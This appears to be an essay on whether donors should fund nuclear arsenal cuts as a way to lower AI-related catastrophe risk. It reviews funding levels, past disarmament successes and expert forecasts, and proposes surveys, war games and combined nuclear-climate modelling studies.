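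AI work attracts much more money than nuclear work. In July 2026 the Hewlett Foundation (2026) announced a five-year, $100 million programme on the security risks of AI, biotechnology and quantum computing. Macroscopic Ventures, a donor in the *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), plans to give away $100 million in 2026, about three times Founders Pledge's estimate of what all nuclear philanthropy was spending each year. If Anthropic and OpenAI go public, new giving from AI fortunes might reach about $40 billion a year across all causes, according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*.

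This is a decent argument for giving the next million dollars to nuclear work, because the best projects in a poorly funded field may still need a donor. But governments pay for most of the diplomacy, intelligence and safety equipment that keeps nuclear weapons under control, so losing MacArthur's grants reduced total funding by a much smaller share than it reduced philanthropic funding. A field can also be short of money because donors could not see what their money achieved. Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks* reports that MacArthur left after its board decided there was "no longer a line of sight" to its goal. That goal, to end the production of weapons-usable material and eliminate the stockpiles by 2025, was extremely ambitious.

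### What can donors achieve?

The best precedent for a donor who wants fewer warheads is research that the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded in the early 1990s on what would happen to Soviet nuclear weapons as the country broke apart. The research helped Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar pass a law under which the United States paid to secure and destroy many of those weapons. Founders Pledge estimates that the foundations spent $5–10 million and the government more than $5 billion, and that the programme eliminated over 7,500 warheads. If the foundations deserve a tenth of the credit and spent $10 million, they eliminated about 75 warheads per million dollars.

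A donor shouldn't expect to repeat this. The Soviet Union had just collapsed, its successor states needed money, and the senators were already considering a law. Now Russia, China and the United States are all replacing or adding weapons. Still, Founders Pledge is right that a small grant can be worth a lot if it changes how a government spends billions.

Founders Pledge advises donors to minimize the expected damage from war, rather than make disarmament the main goal, and to concentrate on the great powers because their wars would be by far the worst. It thinks donors have especially neglected ways to limit a nuclear war after the first explosion, such as hotlines that would still work and plans for stopping a small nuclear war from becoming a large one. These measures would also help with AI risk, because if a false alarm or an AI-written briefing led to one launch, a working hotline might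 prevent further launches.

The guide also gives a reason to worry about very deep cuts. States that gave up nuclear weapons might replace them with biological ones. As evidence, the guide cites Britain, France and the United States, which lost interest in biological weapons as their nuclear programmes grew. Biological weapons could be more dangerous than nuclear ones because a single stolen sample could start a pandemic, and AI might remove some of the technical obstacles to making them.

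The Soviet Union built a huge secret biological weapons programme while it had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads, so a large nuclear arsenal does not guarantee that a country will forgo biological weapons. A country that kept a few hundred warheads would still have a nuclear deterrent and little need for a substitute. The objection that countries would turn to biological weapons is therefore much stronger against abolition than against cuts.

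### Are cuts worth having even without the AI argument?

The ordinary danger of nuclear war may be a better reason for cuts than AI is. For *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024), Williams, Karger and colleagues asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of predicting events, how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people by 2045. The experts' median estimate was 5 percent, and the superforecasters' was 1 percent.

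Even if such a war killed only 10 million people, the experts' probability would imply 500,000 expected deaths, and the superforecasters' would imply 100,000. A war between Russia and the United States could kill hundreds of times as many. A cut that reduced these deaths would be valuable even if AI never threatened anyone, and even if the cut took until 2035.

Someone with a budget for AI risk can't count most of this benefit, though someone who wants to prevent deaths from any cause can count all of it. The latter has to compare arsenal cuts with pandemic prevention, malaria nets and other nuclear policies, as well as with AI safety. Open Nuclear Network's *ONN Webinar Recap* reports that, of the six policies Williams and colleagues tested, crisis-communication networks and fail-safe reviews scored highest for reducing the risk. Both would also help with AI, and neither requires a treaty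 on warheads.

The answer also depends on who is doing the work. A machine-learning engineer would probably do more good by making AI systems safer than by learning to negotiate missile limits. The reverse is probably true of a former missile officer or arms control diplomat, who already knows how to do nuclear work and would lose little by adding AI to the reasons for it.

### What research exists?

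In *Technological developments that could increase risks from nuclear weapons*, Aird and Aldred rate 17 kinds of technology by how much they would affect nuclear risk, how likely or close they are, and how much people with altruistic motives could steer them. Advances in AI and in cyberattack or defence score medium to high on the first two criteria and medium on the third. Better detection of nuclear launchers, which would threaten small arsenals most, scores the same on the first two, but they rate it harder to steer.

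The ratings are quick guesses, and the authors did most of the work in 2021 and 2022, before recent AI systems existed. The ratings also mostly leave out ways technology could make nuclear weapons safer. In a companion post, MichaelA suggests completing the work with forecasts, rough numerical models and surveys of experts. MichaelA also argues that even a very large nuclear war fought with today's weapons is very unlikely to lead fairly directly to an existential catastrophe, and that much of the long-term danger therefore comes from technologies that could change this. If that is right, steering those technologies might do more for humanity's survival than cutting warheads, though the billions of deaths in such a war would matter just as much.

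*Converging Risks*, which draws on workshops with more than 300 participants, treats risk as threat × vulnerability × consequence. Making AI systems safer reduces the threat, taking nuclear weapons off high alert reduces the vulnerability, and cutting warheads reduces the consequence. Because the three factors are multiplied, halving any one halves the risk, so in principle donors should choose whichever is cheapest to halve. The report also advises policymakers to ask whether evidence will arrive in time to change course, which is a good test for any new study.

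### Which studies would help most?

The first step would be a survey on how much of the risk from AI depends on nuclear weapons, since so much else depends on the answer. Researchers could recruit about 50 AI safety specialists, 50 nuclear specialists and 50 superforecasters. Each would estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2035, and then how much lower it would be if there were no nuclear weapons, if each nuclear country had 300 warheads, if today's arsenals were off alert, or if countries ended launch on warning. The participants would read each other's reasons and answer again. If the two groups of specialists still disagreed, researchers could at least tell from their reasons whether they disagreed about AI's motives, the behaviour of governments or the definition of a catastrophe.

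Two earlier forecasting exercises are good models for this. A 2022 tournament asked 169 forecasters about nuclear catastrophe and extinction (Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?*). For the Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2024), professional forecasters judged how likely various confidence-building measures were to succeed. Founders Pledge warns that nobody can properly score forecasts of such rare events. Researchers could partly address this problem by adding questions that will have answers within a year, such as whether an AI model will break into a defended test network from outside, and giving more weight to the forecasters who get those right.

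War games could test how people behave with different arsenals. Each team would face the same crisis, including a false warning and a convincing AI-generated video. Half the teams would have 3,000 warheads and half would have 300. In each group, some teams could launch within minutes and others would need two days. The organisers would record whether each team raised its alert level, gave launch authority to lower commanders, or fired.

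The experiment would need many games. If 20 percent of teams launched under one condition and 10 percent under another, researchers would need about 200 games of each kind for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The design above needs only 400 games in total, because every game provides evidence about both arsenal size and alert status. It would be cheaper to run short games with students and online volunteers first, then repeat the most interesting ones with former officials. According to its list of grants, Carnegie Corporation of New York has given the Atlantic Council $385,000 for war games about limited nuclear strikes, so this kind of work can attract funding. Because players know that nobody will really die, the differences between conditions would be more informative than the number of launches.

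A third project would combine models of nuclear forces with climate models. For each possible arsenal, a computer would simulate an AI-aided first strike many times, count the surviving warheads, assign them to targets, and estimate the resulting soot and famine. This could show whether any arsenal is large enough to deter an attack but too small to cause a global famine.

Even a very simple model of an attack on nuclear launchers gives useful results. Suppose the attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each single-warhead launcher. The chance that fewer than five survive is 44 percent for a state with 100 launchers, 3 percent with 200, and less than 0.1 percent with 400. A realistic model would also need to include decoys, submarines, missile defences and failures that affect every launcher at once. The other half of the analysis is the effects of a nuclear war. The University of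 Wisconsin–Madison already has a $491,000 grant from the nuclear consortium to model these, and its work could supply much of that half.

The cheapest study would estimate how long each measure would take, from a president's order to the last step. Researchers could interview retired missile crews, engineers and treaty inspectors, then ask a second group to look for shortcuts. A few months of interviews would be enough to separate the cuts that governments could finish by 2029 from those that would take until the mid-2030s.
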